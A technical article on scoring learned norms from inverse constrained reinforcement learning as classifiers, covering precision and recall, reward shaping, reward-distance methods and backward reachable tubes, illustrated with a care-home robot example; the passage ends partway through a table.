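# Scoring learned norms as classifiers of permitted and forbidden actions

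## Treating a learned norm as a classifier

In research on artificial agents, a norm is a standard that sorts behaviour into permitted and forbidden. Engineers can build some norms into a machine in advance, such as a top speed for a robot arm. Nobody has written down many of the others, so researchers have developed methods that infer them from records of how people, or agents that already obey the norm, behave. The output of such a method is called a learned norm. It can be a rule, a cost function (which gives worse actions higher numbers) or a reward function (which gives better actions higher numbers). One way to check and compare these different forms is to treat each as a classifier, which in machine learning means anything that assigns cases to classes. The tester picks a large number of actions, finds out whether the learned norm forbids each one, and counts how often that classification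 agrees with the true norm, meaning the norm used as the standard for the check.

Treating a learned norm as a classifier fits a common definition of a norm. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, written as a function that returns 1 for permissible behaviour and 0 for the rest. In its test, a newcomer must infer a community's hidden norm by watching who does what and who gets a reprimand. Forbidden moves are possible but draw a public sanction. The best language model in the test, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes on the layout where it had learned the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of episodes, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures therefore came from what it had learned rather than from an inability to comply,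 which is a good reason to score a learned norm separately from the agent that follows it.

### States, actions and demonstrations

A state is a situation, described in as much detail as the decision requires, such as where the robot stands, who else is in the room and whether the television is on. An action is one thing the robot could do next. A state and an action together form a state-action pair. Permission applies to the pair because the robot may change the channel in an empty lounge but not while someone is watching a film. A trajectory is the whole sequence of state-action pairs in an episode, such as one delivery of a tray from the kitchen to a bedroom. A policy is an agent's way of choosing actions in each state. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of someone who, the learner assumes, obeys the true norm. The nominal reward is the reward for the task alone, before anyone adds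 a norm, such as points for delivering the tray minus a small penalty for each step.

A norm's forbidden set is all the state-action pairs it rules out. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a general model of driving that includes speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car and road, a speed limit rules out speeds above 100 km/h, and the engine rules out accelerations above 4 m/s². They put both limits into the same constraint set. An observer who only watches the car has little choice but to do the same, because in both cases the only evidence is that certain pairs never occur. Li and colleagues can distinguish the two kinds of limit only because their newcomer also sees sanctions.

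### Inferring a norm from forgone reward

Learning a norm from demonstrations relies on noticing when the demonstrators pass up reward. Suppose that the shortest way from the kitchen to the bedrooms runs through the lounge, but staff with trays always walk round it. The short way would earn them more reward, so if they are trying to earn it, something must forbid that route. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) formalise this argument as a lemma in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. The lemma concerns an expert whose trajectory earns the most that any permitted trajectory can earn. From a state on that trajectory, the agent takes a different sequence of actions for a few steps. If the reward from those steps, plus the most the agent could still earn afterwards without breaking the norm, exceeds what the expert earns from that state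 on, then at least one of the substituted steps was forbidden. The proof is by contradiction, since if all those steps were permitted, they would form part of a permitted trajectory better than the expert's. The lemma requires a truly optimal expert and an exact model of what each action leads to, and it shows only that some step in the sequence is forbidden, not which one.

### Three forms and one question

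The same demonstrations can support different kinds of learned norms. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which the shortest path earns a reward of 10, the second shortest earns 9, and the expert always takes the second. One learner may infer that a state on the shortest path is forbidden, while another may infer that entering this state carries a penalty of slightly more than 1. Both norms reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly, but there is no obvious way to measure the difference between a prohibition and a penalty.

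Two learned norms of the same form are not much easier to compare. With reward functions the trouble is that different numbers can amount to the same instructions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, treat two reward functions R_A and R_B as equivalent when

R_B(s, a, s′) = λ R_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every state s, action a and next state s′. Here λ is any positive number, γ is the discount that the agent applies to later rewards, and Φ attaches an arbitrary number to each state. The agent collects Φ on entering a state and gives it back on leaving, so over a long run everything cancels except a term that depends on the starting state. Equivalent reward functions therefore have the same best policies, however different their values look. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes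 further and gives the exact conditions under which two reward functions rank all policies alike, good and bad.

The wording of a learned rule is also a poor guide to its accuracy, even though rules look more readable. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, learned logical formulas about the order of events from demonstrations of simulated robot tasks, then checked whether trajectories that obeyed the learned formula also obeyed the true one. In both a wiping task and a navigation task that required visiting a red, a green and a blue region in that order, the learned formula arranged its clauses differently from the true one. None of the wiping trajectories broke the true formula, but 18.5% of the navigation trajectories did.

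A rule, a cost function and a reward function can each divide state-action pairs into forbidden and permitted. A rule does so directly, while the other two give a graded output, a number that needs a threshold to classify the pair. Each state-action pair that a tester uses to evaluate a learned norm is a query, and the tester can compare two norms of any form by evaluating them on the same queries.

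Some methods train a classifier as part of the learning itself. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts an approach in which one step trains the constraint to separate the states that the learner's own policy visits from those that the expert visits. Because the labels record only who visited each state, the constraint can wrongly forbid a permitted state that the expert had no reason to enter. A constraint that does well on this training task therefore still needs to be checked against the true norm.

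The usual alternative to querying a learned norm directly is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave and colleagues objected that a bad result may come from the training rather than the norm, and that a good result may hold only in the test environment.

### The care-home robot

Li and colleagues introduce their test with a care home, where newcomers must learn unwritten expectations about where to walk, when they may change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. A robot in such a home might have exactly 1,000 possible state-action pairs, of which the true norm forbids 50. After watching the staff for some weeks, the robot has learned a norm that forbids 60 pairs, 40 of which are truly forbidden. The tester uses the learned norm to classify each pair once. "Forbidden" is the positive class, as disease is in a medical test, so a false positive is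 a permitted pair that the learned norm forbids.

| | True norm forbids | True norm permits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned norm forbids** | 40 correct prohibitions | 20 false prohibitions | 60 |
| **Learned norm permits** | 10 missed prohibitions | 930 correct permissions | 940 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false prohibition might be a refusal to cross the lounge when it is empty. A missed prohibition might be permission to change the channel while residents are watching. Both errors follow from how the robot learned. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of pairs may count as a constraint, the best-fitting explanation is always to forbid everything absent from the demonstrations, which would produce many false prohibitions. They avoid this by adding one small constraint at a time and stopping early. Their method also missed a prohibition in a simulation where agents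 had to cross a grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The true norm forbade diagonal moves up and to the left, but the method never found this because agents making that journey had no reason to move that way. When Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the method made both errors. It found the obstacle but missed some of the squares under it, and it marked three squares as forbidden where there was no obstacle.

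Four ratios summarise the table. Precision is the share of the learned norm's prohibitions that are right:

precision = correct prohibitions / (correct prohibitions + false prohibitions) = 40 / 60 = 67%

Recall is the share of truly forbidden pairs that the learned norm forbids:

recall = correct prohibitions / (correct prohibitions + missed prohibitions) = 40 / 50 = 80%

The false positive rate is the share of truly permitted pairs that the learned norm forbids:

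false positive rate = false prohibitions / (false prohibitions + correct permissions) = 20 / 950 = 2.1%

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right:

accuracy = (correct prohibitions + correct permissions) / all queries = 970 / 1,000 = 97%

The same 20 errors affect both precision and the false positive rate, but they affect precision much more. A third of the robot's refusals are mistaken, although it wrongly refuses only about one permitted action in fifty. Papers do not always distinguish the two measures. Scobee and Sastry use "false positive rate" for the proportion of the constraints their method selects that are not real, which is one minus precision. By that definition, the care-home robot's rate is 33%, about sixteen times the 2.1% above. Papers also differ in what they count. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) reports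 precision and recall over whole norms that a learner has or has not acquired, whereas the table above counts single state-action pairs.

Accuracy is the most familiar of the four measures and the least useful here. A learned norm that forbids nothing classifies all 950 permitted pairs correctly and scores 95%, two points below the robot's norm. Yet the robot's norm catches 40 of the 50 forbidden pairs, while the empty norm catches none. The empty norm's recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because it forbids nothing.

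Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) report a real case of this in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*. Their robot learned rules about other people's property, such as a ban on throwing away anything that has an owner, and they scored the rules in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. A baseline that allowed every action had an accuracy of 0.583. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is zero when there are no correct prohibitions, was 0.000. Rules that the robot learned from a quarter of the permissions, with certain knowledge of who owned what, had an accuracy of 0.787 and an F1 score of 0.523. On accuracy alone, those rules look like a modest improvement on having no rules. An empty norm is more accurate when forbidden actions are rarer, and the baseline's accuracy was below the 95% in the care home only because forbidden actions were far more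 common among the blocks.

### The three choices behind a score

Each of these figures depends not only on the learned norm but also on what the tester takes as the true answers, the threshold that turns a graded output into a verdict, and the queries, including the probability of drawing each one (the query distribution). The care-home example fixes all three by stipulation. If the staff reviewed the 20 false prohibitions and decided that a robot ought not to do 10 of those things, precision would rise from 67% to 83% and recall from 80% to 83%, without any change in what the robot had learned.

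Zhang and colleagues made these choices when they compared three learned scores on four simulated mazes. One of the scores came from an imitation method that was not designed to output a constraint. For the true answers, they used the unsafe region they had drawn into each maze. For the queries, they used a uniform grid of 161 by 161 positions, with the agent at rest. Because the raw scores ran on different scales, they set the threshold by rank, counting the 15% of positions with the highest scores as forbidden in each case. They then divided the area shared by the learned and true forbidden sets by the total area the two sets covered. By this measure, the care-home robot would score 40 / 70, or 57%. Their own method averaged 0.707, and the other two averaged 0.425 and 0.379.

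The comparison is fair in that all three methods were tested under the same conditions, but those conditions affect the result. A cutoff by rank makes every learned forbidden set about the same size, whatever the size of the true one, and a uniform grid gives a remote corner of the maze the same weight as the route to the goal.

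## Getting a yes-or-no answer from a rule, a cost or a reward

Before counting errors, a tester has to turn each learned norm into a function that takes a query and returns "forbidden" or "permitted". This is nearly routine for rules and lists of forbidden pairs. Costs need more care, because the tester has to know what the number measures and over how much behaviour it is summed. Rewards are the hardest to convert, because the reward for a single step often doesn't determine the answer, and the usual fixes recover only part of the missing information.

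### Rules and their exceptions

A rule names an action and the conditions under which nobody may take it. In the ownership system that Tan and colleagues built, the rule "forbid trash if ownedBy any" forbids throwing away any object that has an owner. The system also stores permissions and prohibitions for particular objects, so that a robot can handle everything Blake owns except a favourite pencil, and it checks these before the robot acts. To answer a query, the tester therefore checks for these exceptions first, then checks that the action is the one in the rule and that the conditions hold in the state. A tester who skipped the exceptions would score a cruder norm than the one the robot follows.

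Many queries will match no rule. Tan and colleagues treat anything that no rule forbids as allowed. The opposite default would produce a very different score. If the care-home robot's rules listed only its 60 prohibitions, and the tester treated every unlisted pair as forbidden too, the norm would forbid all 1,000 pairs, giving a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%.

Two rules conflict when one forbids a pair that the other allows. For example, a robot might be banned from entering bedrooms at night but allowed to enter whenever a resident calls. Tan and colleagues resolve most conflicts during learning. When an instructor allows something that an existing rule forbids, their algorithm searches for a narrower version of the rule that covers the allowed case and as few known prohibitions as possible. If it finds a good enough one, it cuts that part out of the original rule. A rule set without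 this kind of clean-up needs an order of priority, and the tester must use the same order as the robot.

Even a rule can give a graded output. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, and knows of no other possible owner, the rule against throwing away owned objects evaluates to 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone only if that value is above a threshold set by the user. A rule about the order of events can be evaluated only on a trajectory, not on a single pair.

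### Constraint sets and constraint networks

A hard constraint is one that an agent may never break, whatever the reward. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the constraint set as every pair with a non-zero cost,

C = {(s, a) : c(s, a) ≠ 0},

and require the agent to give each of those pairs a probability of zero. The tester only has to look up whether the pair is in C.

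The one complication is that the constraints may not come as state-action pairs. Scobee and Sastry infer constraints on states, actions and features of the environment, so the tester has to expand them into pairs before scoring. For example, if the lounge is off limits, the forbidden pair could be the step into the lounge or anything the robot does once inside. Either convention works if the tester uses the same one for the learned and true norms. Otherwise, a correctly learned prohibition will count as a false prohibition on the pairs from one convention and a missed prohibition on the pairs from the other.

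When states and actions are continuous, nobody can list every pair, so Anwar and colleagues train a neural network instead. Its output lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted), and the cost is one minus the output. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) uses the opposite convention, in which a higher output means worse behaviour. Confusing the two reverses every verdict. The care-home robot's norm would then forbid the 940 pairs it used to permit, of which only 10 are truly forbidden. Its precision would fall from 67% to 1.1% and its recall from 80% to 20%. Scores that low would probably make someone check the code, but the mistake could easily go unnoticed if the norm was mediocre to begin with.

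A network also needs a cutoff, because its output never quite reaches 0 or 1. Under the strict definition of C, every pair would have a small non-zero cost and so be forbidden. For the same reason, a strict limit of zero in training would have left the agent with no acceptable policy, so Anwar and colleagues allowed a very small total cost. They also added a term that pushes the outputs towards 1, because they wanted the fewest constraints that explain the demonstrations. Because this term favours permission, there is no particular reason to put the cutoff at 0.5. A cutoff for pairs also doesn't carry over to trajectories, because they score a trajectory by multiplying the outputs of all its steps. A hundred steps at 0.99 each give 0.37, although each step looks permitted on its own.

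### Costs with a budget

Some norms limit a total. They attach a cost c to each pair and set a budget β, and a trajectory is acceptable if

c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ≤ β,

where γ is again the discount on later steps. Suppose that a care home has three shortcuts, through the lounge, the dining room and the conservatory. Each costs 1, the budget for a delivery round is 2, and γ is 1. The robot may take any two of the shortcuts. It may not take all three, so the norm forbids the third shortcut, whichever it is. No list of pairs can express this. If the tester forbids every pair with a positive cost, all three shortcuts become false prohibitions on a round where the robot takes only one. If the tester forbids none of them, the norm will never object to a round with three.

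The remedy is to add the running total to the state. Going through the lounge is then permitted after one shortcut but forbidden after two. A step is forbidden if the cost so far, the cost of the step and the least further cost needed to finish add up to more than the budget. The last term matters when the robot cannot finish from the next state without further cost. A pair is forbidden regardless of history only if its own cost, plus any cost that must follow, exceeds the whole budget.

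When costs are discounted, whether shortcuts exceed the budget depends on when they happen. With γ = 0.9, three shortcuts in the first three steps have a total cost of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, which exceeds the budget. If the same three shortcuts start ten steps later, their total cost is 0.94, which is within the budget.

Many papers apply the budget to an average over trajectories. Gaurav and colleagues give the example of a limit of 3 units of energy. A hard constraint applies the limit to every trajectory, while a soft constraint applies it only to the average, so some trajectories may use more. In the care home, a robot that took three shortcuts on half its rounds and one on the rest would average exactly 2 and stay within the norm, so even the third shortcut is no longer forbidden. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues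 (2024) accordingly define the safe set as a set of policies and prove that any mixture of safe policies is itself safe. A tester who wants verdicts on pairs or trajectories from such a norm has to replace it with a per-trajectory budget, which is stricter, and should report doing so.

The cost function alone does not determine the norm either. Gaurav and colleagues note that multiplying the cost and the budget by the same number gives an equivalent constraint, so giving a shortcut a cost of 10 under a budget of 20 is equivalent to giving it a cost of 1 under a budget of 2. The tester therefore needs to know the budget for a cutoff on the cost to be meaningful.

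### Why a cutoff on reward misleads

A reward function measures usefulness as well as permission, so it can misclassify actions if we treat it as a cost function with the sign reversed and forbid every pair whose reward falls below some cutoff. A robot that turns on the spot for a minute gets a low reward because it is wasting time, but no norm forbids this. A forbidden shortcut may still have a fairly high reward because it delivers the tray sooner.

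A deeper problem is that the reward for a single step is partly arbitrary. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′ does not change which policy is best. Engineers use such additions, called potential-based shaping after the potential Φ, to give a learning agent hints along the way. Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted additions sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The term Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. The other term approaches zero over a long run if γ is below 1, and it is zero in an episode that ends in a state where Φ is zero. Every policy's total from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

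Shaping can still change the verdicts on individual steps. Suppose the care-home robot can carry a tray from the kitchen to a bedroom through the lounge or along the corridor, and the true norm forbids taking a tray into the lounge. A learned reward function gives −8 for stepping from the kitchen into the lounge, −1 for stepping into the corridor, and 10 for reaching the bedroom from either. The tester classifies any step with a reward below −5 as forbidden, which is correct for all four steps. Shaping is then added with γ = 1 and potentials of 0 in the kitchen, 6 in the lounge, −6 in the corridor and 0 in the bedroom.

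| Step | True norm | Original reward | Shaping | Shaped reward | Verdict on shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to lounge | Forbids | −8 | +6 | −2 | Permitted |
| Kitchen to corridor | Permits | −1 | −6 | −7 | Forbidden |
| Lounge to bedroom | Permits | 10 | −6 | 4 | Permitted |
| Corridor to bedroom | Permits | 10 | +6 | 16 | Permitted |

The lounge route earns 2 in total and the corridor route earns 9, both before and after shaping, so a robot trained on either function takes the corridor. But at the same cutoff, the shaped function produces one missed prohibition and one false prohibition, and its precision and recall are both zero. Moving the cutoff cannot correct both errors, because the forbidden step now has a higher reward than the permitted one. Rescaling can also cause errors. If the original rewards were divided by ten, entering the lounge would earn −0.8, and the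 same cutoff would permit it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited demonstrations can leave the potentials undetermined. Their result covers demonstrators who usually take better actions but sometimes err, with worse errors less likely. Which potentials end up in the learned reward then depends on the learning method. The demonstrations also leave open how the reward for an action divides among its possible outcomes, provided the average stays the same. If a reward function takes the next state as an input, the tester should therefore average over next states before assigning a number to a state-action pair.

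### Subtracting the nominal reward

If the tester knows the nominal reward, they can subtract it from the learned reward and treat the remainder as a penalty. Suppose the nominal reward in the example is −1 for leaving the kitchen by either route and 10 for reaching the bedroom. Subtracting it from the original learned rewards leaves −7 for entering the lounge and 0 for the other three steps, which matches the norm exactly. The subtraction also separates forbidden actions from useless ones, because an action that only wastes time has a low nominal reward, which the subtraction removes.

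After shaping, the same subtraction leaves −1 for entering the lounge, −6 for entering the corridor, −6 for going from the lounge to the bedroom and +6 for going from the corridor to the bedroom. Entering the lounge, the forbidden step, now has a smaller penalty than two permitted steps. Subtraction is therefore safe only if the learning method rules out shaping. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) rules it out by defining the norm as a penalty the agent incurs each time it violates a constraint, so the remainder shows whether a violation occurred. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same demonstrations, so methods that infer constraints generally take the nominal reward as known and look for the smallest set of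 constraints that fits.

Even a clean remainder is a penalty, which an agent may accept if the reward is large enough. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the expert forgoes the shortest path, worth 10, for one worth 9, and a penalty of 1.1 on the shortest path is enough to explain the choice. If the longer path were worth only 8.8, an agent with that penalty would take the shortest path, for 8.9, whereas a prohibition would still rule that path out.

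Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, under certain conditions, maximising reward within a budget on average cost has the same solution as maximising the reward minus a fixed penalty per unit of cost. One condition is that the objective includes a term, such as a bonus for randomness, that makes the best policy unique. In the home with three shortcuts and an average budget, subtracting the nominal reward from the penalised reward would then leave the same negative number on every shortcut. A cutoff on that number would forbid either all the shortcuts or none, although the norm limits only their average cost and forbids none of them individually.

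Without a budget term, a penalty may not be able to express the norm at all. Suppose a robot may cross the lounge on at most half its deliveries, on average, and crossing saves time. Its best policy is to cross exactly half the time. A reward function with no budget makes that policy optimal only if crossing and going round are worth the same, but then always crossing, which breaks the norm, is optimal too. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some problems, every reward function that could explain the expert also makes a norm-breaking policy optimal. They also show that two tasks with the same constraint may have no penalty that works for both. If crossing saves 5 in one task and 1 in the other, the penalty for crossing would have to be exactly 5 in the first and exactly 1 in the second. A method that then turns the penalty into a probability has all these problems too.

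### Standard forms of reward

Shaping can also be removed by rewriting each reward function in a standard form that comes out the same whatever Φ was. Gleave and colleagues do this in a method called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). They replace R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn independently. Raising Φ(s) lowers the reward for the step out of s, but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average. The term for s′ cancels the other half of the shaping, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between two standardised functions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which ignores scale. In a grid of nine squares, Gleave and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped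 and rescaled version that looked quite different, and the distance was 0.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of standard forms that also remove the arbitrary division of reward among next states. One of them is

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over the next states S′ that the action can lead to, and V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from s onwards under some fixed policy. This quantity is known as the advantage. It measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy would do on average in that state. The course notes *Reward Shaping* show why it survives shaping: the value of the action and the value of the state both fall by Φ(s), so the difference between them does not change.

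In the tray example, suppose the fixed policy chooses either kitchen door with equal probability. With the original rewards, V is 10 in the lounge, 10 in the corridor and (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5 in the kitchen. Entering the lounge therefore scores −8 − 5.5 + 10 = −3.5, and entering the corridor scores −1 − 5.5 + 10 = 3.5. With the shaped rewards, V is 4 in the lounge, 16 in the corridor and still 5.5 in the kitchen, which gives −2 − 5.5 + 4 = −3.5 and −7 − 5.5 + 16 = 3.5. The two reward functions now give the same score for every step, and a cutoff such as −2 gives the correct verdict in all four cases. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst totals, here 9 − 2 = 7, also removes the scale and gives −0.5 and 0.5.

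STARC distances are zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments to test how closely different distances tracked regret, the reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong function. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC distance based on the advantage.

Both methods, however, measure the distance between two whole reward functions and were not designed to identify forbidden actions. A tester who wants a yes-or-no answer has to apply a cutoff to the standard form itself, which brings back the problem of useless actions. If the robot could also take the tray through the garden, at a cost of 8 because of the long walk, the garden and the lounge would have the same advantage, although only the lounge is forbidden. The advantage is also relative to the state,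 so the worst action scores below zero even where every action is permitted, and the least bad may score above zero where every action is forbidden.

Reward distances are also hard to estimate in practice. EPIC's independent draws include steps that cannot happen, such as jumping from one end of a building to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this means evaluating a learned reward on inputs unlike any in its training data, where its values are inaccurate. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos note that a grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their standard form adds further averages to cope with the missing transitions. They also point out that computing the values STARC needs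 can take about as much work as training a policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid. In a simulated reaching task, sampling noise led Skalse and colleagues to estimate a distance of about 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself, when the true distance was 0. Their estimate for the same function with its sign reversed was 1.71, so the estimates were inaccurate but in the right order.

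### Asking for preferences between trajectories

The tester can avoid single-step rewards by asking which of two trajectories has the higher total reward. If both start in the same state, end in the same state and take the same number of steps, shaping changes both totals by the same amount, so it cannot change which is higher. In the tray example, the corridor route totals 9 and the lounge route totals 2 under both reward functions. The trajectories must be complete. After only one step, the totals are −8 and −1 under the original rewards but −2 and −7 under the shaped ones, so shaping reverses the preference.

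Fragments are more useful at an earlier stage, as training data. In their work on identifiability, Skalse and colleagues modelled people who choose between two pieces of behaviour and err more often when the two are close in value. Unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories leave the shaping undetermined, but unlimited comparisons of fragments, including a single step against no step, determine the reward for every possible transition. This result depends on people erring in the way the model assumes, because the frequency of errors shows how far apart two options are in value. Comparisons by people who never erred would show only which fragment was better, and in some environments that leaves the size of a penalty almost entirely undetermined.

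A preference for one route doesn't show that the other is forbidden, since the corridor would also score higher than the garden, which is permitted. Subtracting the nominal total from the learned total for each complete trajectory is more informative. The difference is 0 for the corridor route (9 − 9) and for the garden route (2 − 2), whose long walk already lowers its nominal total. For the lounge route it is −7 (2 − 9), with or without the shaping in the table. If the learned reward might be on a different scale, the tester can work out the conversion from two trajectories that are known to be permitted and have different nominal totals.

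This yields a penalty for the lounge route as a whole. To assign that penalty to a single step, the tester needs a second trajectory that differs only in that step. Often none exists, because a different action leads to different states. Zhang and colleagues' lemma about forgone reward has the same limitation.

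## What makes an action truly forbidden

The wording of a norm often doesn't settle the correct verdict on a query. "The robot must not hit anyone" might forbid only the collision, or also the action a few metres earlier that left the robot unable to stop in time. Two testers who agree on the norm can therefore label the same queries differently.

### Failure and unavoidable failure

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, gives the example of a robot driving straight at a wall. At speed v and with maximum braking u, it needs a distance of v²/(2u) to stop. At 2 m/s, with maximum braking of 1 m/s², that is 2 metres, so a robot moving at that speed 1.5 metres from the wall can no longer avoid hitting it.

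In control engineering, the failure set is the set of states in which failure has already happened. The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the agent can no longer avoid failure. It contains the failure set, plus states like the one 1.5 metres from the wall. Where wind or a slippery floor can push the robot off course, the usual definition places a state outside the tube only if the robot can stay safe against every disturbance the model allows.

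*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain conditions, a method for learning constraints from demonstrations recovers the tube rather than the failure set. The argument starts from an expert who earns as much reward as possible without ever entering the failure set. This expert never enters the tube either, because failure would then be certain. An expert told to avoid the whole tube would behave the same way, so safe demonstrations alone cannot show which of the two sets the expert was trying to avoid.

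The next step shows why the learner ends up with the larger set. It compares the expert with a policy that pursues the same reward under no constraint. Both act with some randomness, so each has some chance of visiting every state open to it. A classifier then learns to tell apart the states that the two policies visit. Its ideal output for a state s is

log(ρ₀(s) / ρ_E(s)),

where ρ₀(s) is how often the unconstrained policy visits s and ρ_E(s) is how often the expert does. Inside the tube, the expert's frequency is zero and the output is infinite. Outside it, both frequencies are positive and the output is finite. The states with infinite output are therefore exactly the tube.

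The proof assumes that the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube, which is a demanding requirement for real demonstrators. Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations of several tasks with the same constraint together cover more states. Gaps in coverage can still cause errors. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai built on the theorem and trained a constraint on simulated trips past a round obstacle. The constraint correctly marked the obstacle as unsafe, but also marked open floor further away, where the expert had never been.

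Qadri and colleagues tested their result on two simulated cars that had to pass a circular obstacle. The agile car could change its speed and heading about twice as sharply as the other. They collected about 200 demonstrations for each car, with varied starts and goals, and computed the true tubes numerically. The less agile car had the larger tube, and each learned constraint looked similar to its own car's tube. The agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle itself. Qadri and colleagues think the difference had gone unnoticed because much of the earlier work used similarly agile systems.

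The evidence for a match with the tube is mostly visual. Qadri and colleagues also published accuracy, precision, recall and F1, but according to their chart's caption, these compare the learned set with the failure set. Yang and Sibai judged their labels by eye too. In a pendulum-balancing task, their learned constraint classified as unsafe most states where the pendulum had already left its permitted range, as well as states that lead there.

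The choice between the two sets can change a score substantially. Suppose a tester divides a robot's possible positions and speeds into cells, of which 10 are in the failure set and 16 are in the tube, including those 10. If a learner finds exactly the 16 tube cells, its precision is 10/16, or 62.5%, against the failure set and 100% against the tube. Its recall is 100% against both. A learner that finds only the 10 failure cells has 100% precision against either set, but its recall against the tube is 62.5%. A low precision may therefore mean only that the tester chose the smaller set as the truth.

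The right set depends on how the robot will use the norm. A planner that looks far enough ahead can work with the failure set alone, because it will reject every plan that ends in failure. But many planners look only a short way ahead, and Derajić points out that such a plan can satisfy every constraint and still end at high speed with an obstacle just beyond its endpoint. A robot that checks one action at a time has the same problem, so it needs the tube. The most important state-action pair to forbid is then the one that takes the robot into the tube, because no later action can prevent failure.

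The tube depends on how well an agent can brake and steer, so a norm learned from one robot may be wrong for another. Suppose the 16 cells are the tube of a slow robot, and a more agile robot's tube contains 12 of them. If the slow robot's norm is applied to the agile robot, it wrongly forbids four cells, so its precision is 75%. In the reverse case, the agile robot's norm misses four cells that should be forbidden for the slow robot, so its recall is 75%.

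Qadri and colleagues also considered robots that plan under a norm learned from another robot. An agile robot made to avoid a slow robot's tube is more cautious than it needs to be. If the demonstrator was so agile that its tube was just the failure set, the norm works as well for a slower robot as that robot's own tube would, because planning to avoid the failure set also keeps it out of its own tube.

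A norm learned from a moderately agile robot doesn't seem to make a slow one too cautious, as they claim, if the first robot can do everything the second can. The first robot would fail from any state in its tube, so the slow robot would too, and avoiding those states rules out nothing that was safe for the slow robot. In the example of the wall, suppose the first robot brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s. The slow robot has to start braking 2 metres from the wall to stay out of that robot's tube until it stops, and it needs the same 2 metres to avoid the wall itself.

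Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set by learning one constraint from each of several agents with different dynamics, then forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. They have not tested this. Even with perfect learning, the forbidden set would include any state from which none of the demonstrators could have avoided failure.

### Blocked, pointless and forbidden actions

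An action that nobody takes may be impossible, not worth taking, or forbidden. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a method that is prone to confusing these. The algorithm observes an agent, infers its goal, and lists the other plans that would have reached that goal from the same start. It treats whatever the agent did as a possible obligation and rules out any prohibition on it. Actions that appear only in the other plans become possible prohibitions. Further observations remove obligations that somebody skipped and prohibitions on things that somebody did. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, the algorithm keeps a ban on passing through London as a possible prohibition.

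The algorithm produces false obligations when agents have no alternative plan. If the back door is the only way into the garden, everyone who goes there uses it, and the algorithm infers that they are obliged to. This obligation is equivalent to a ban on every other way into the garden, but no other way exists, so it forbids nothing that anyone could do. Oren and Meneguzzi planned to look at ways of filtering out such false obligations.

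The tester's labels for impossible actions determine whether that mistake affects the score. Suppose the tester adds 30 impossible pairs, such as driving through a wall, to the care-home robot's 1,000 possible ones, and the learned norm forbids all 30.

| Treatment of the 30 impossible pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as truly forbidden | 70 / 90 = 78% | 70 / 80 = 88% |
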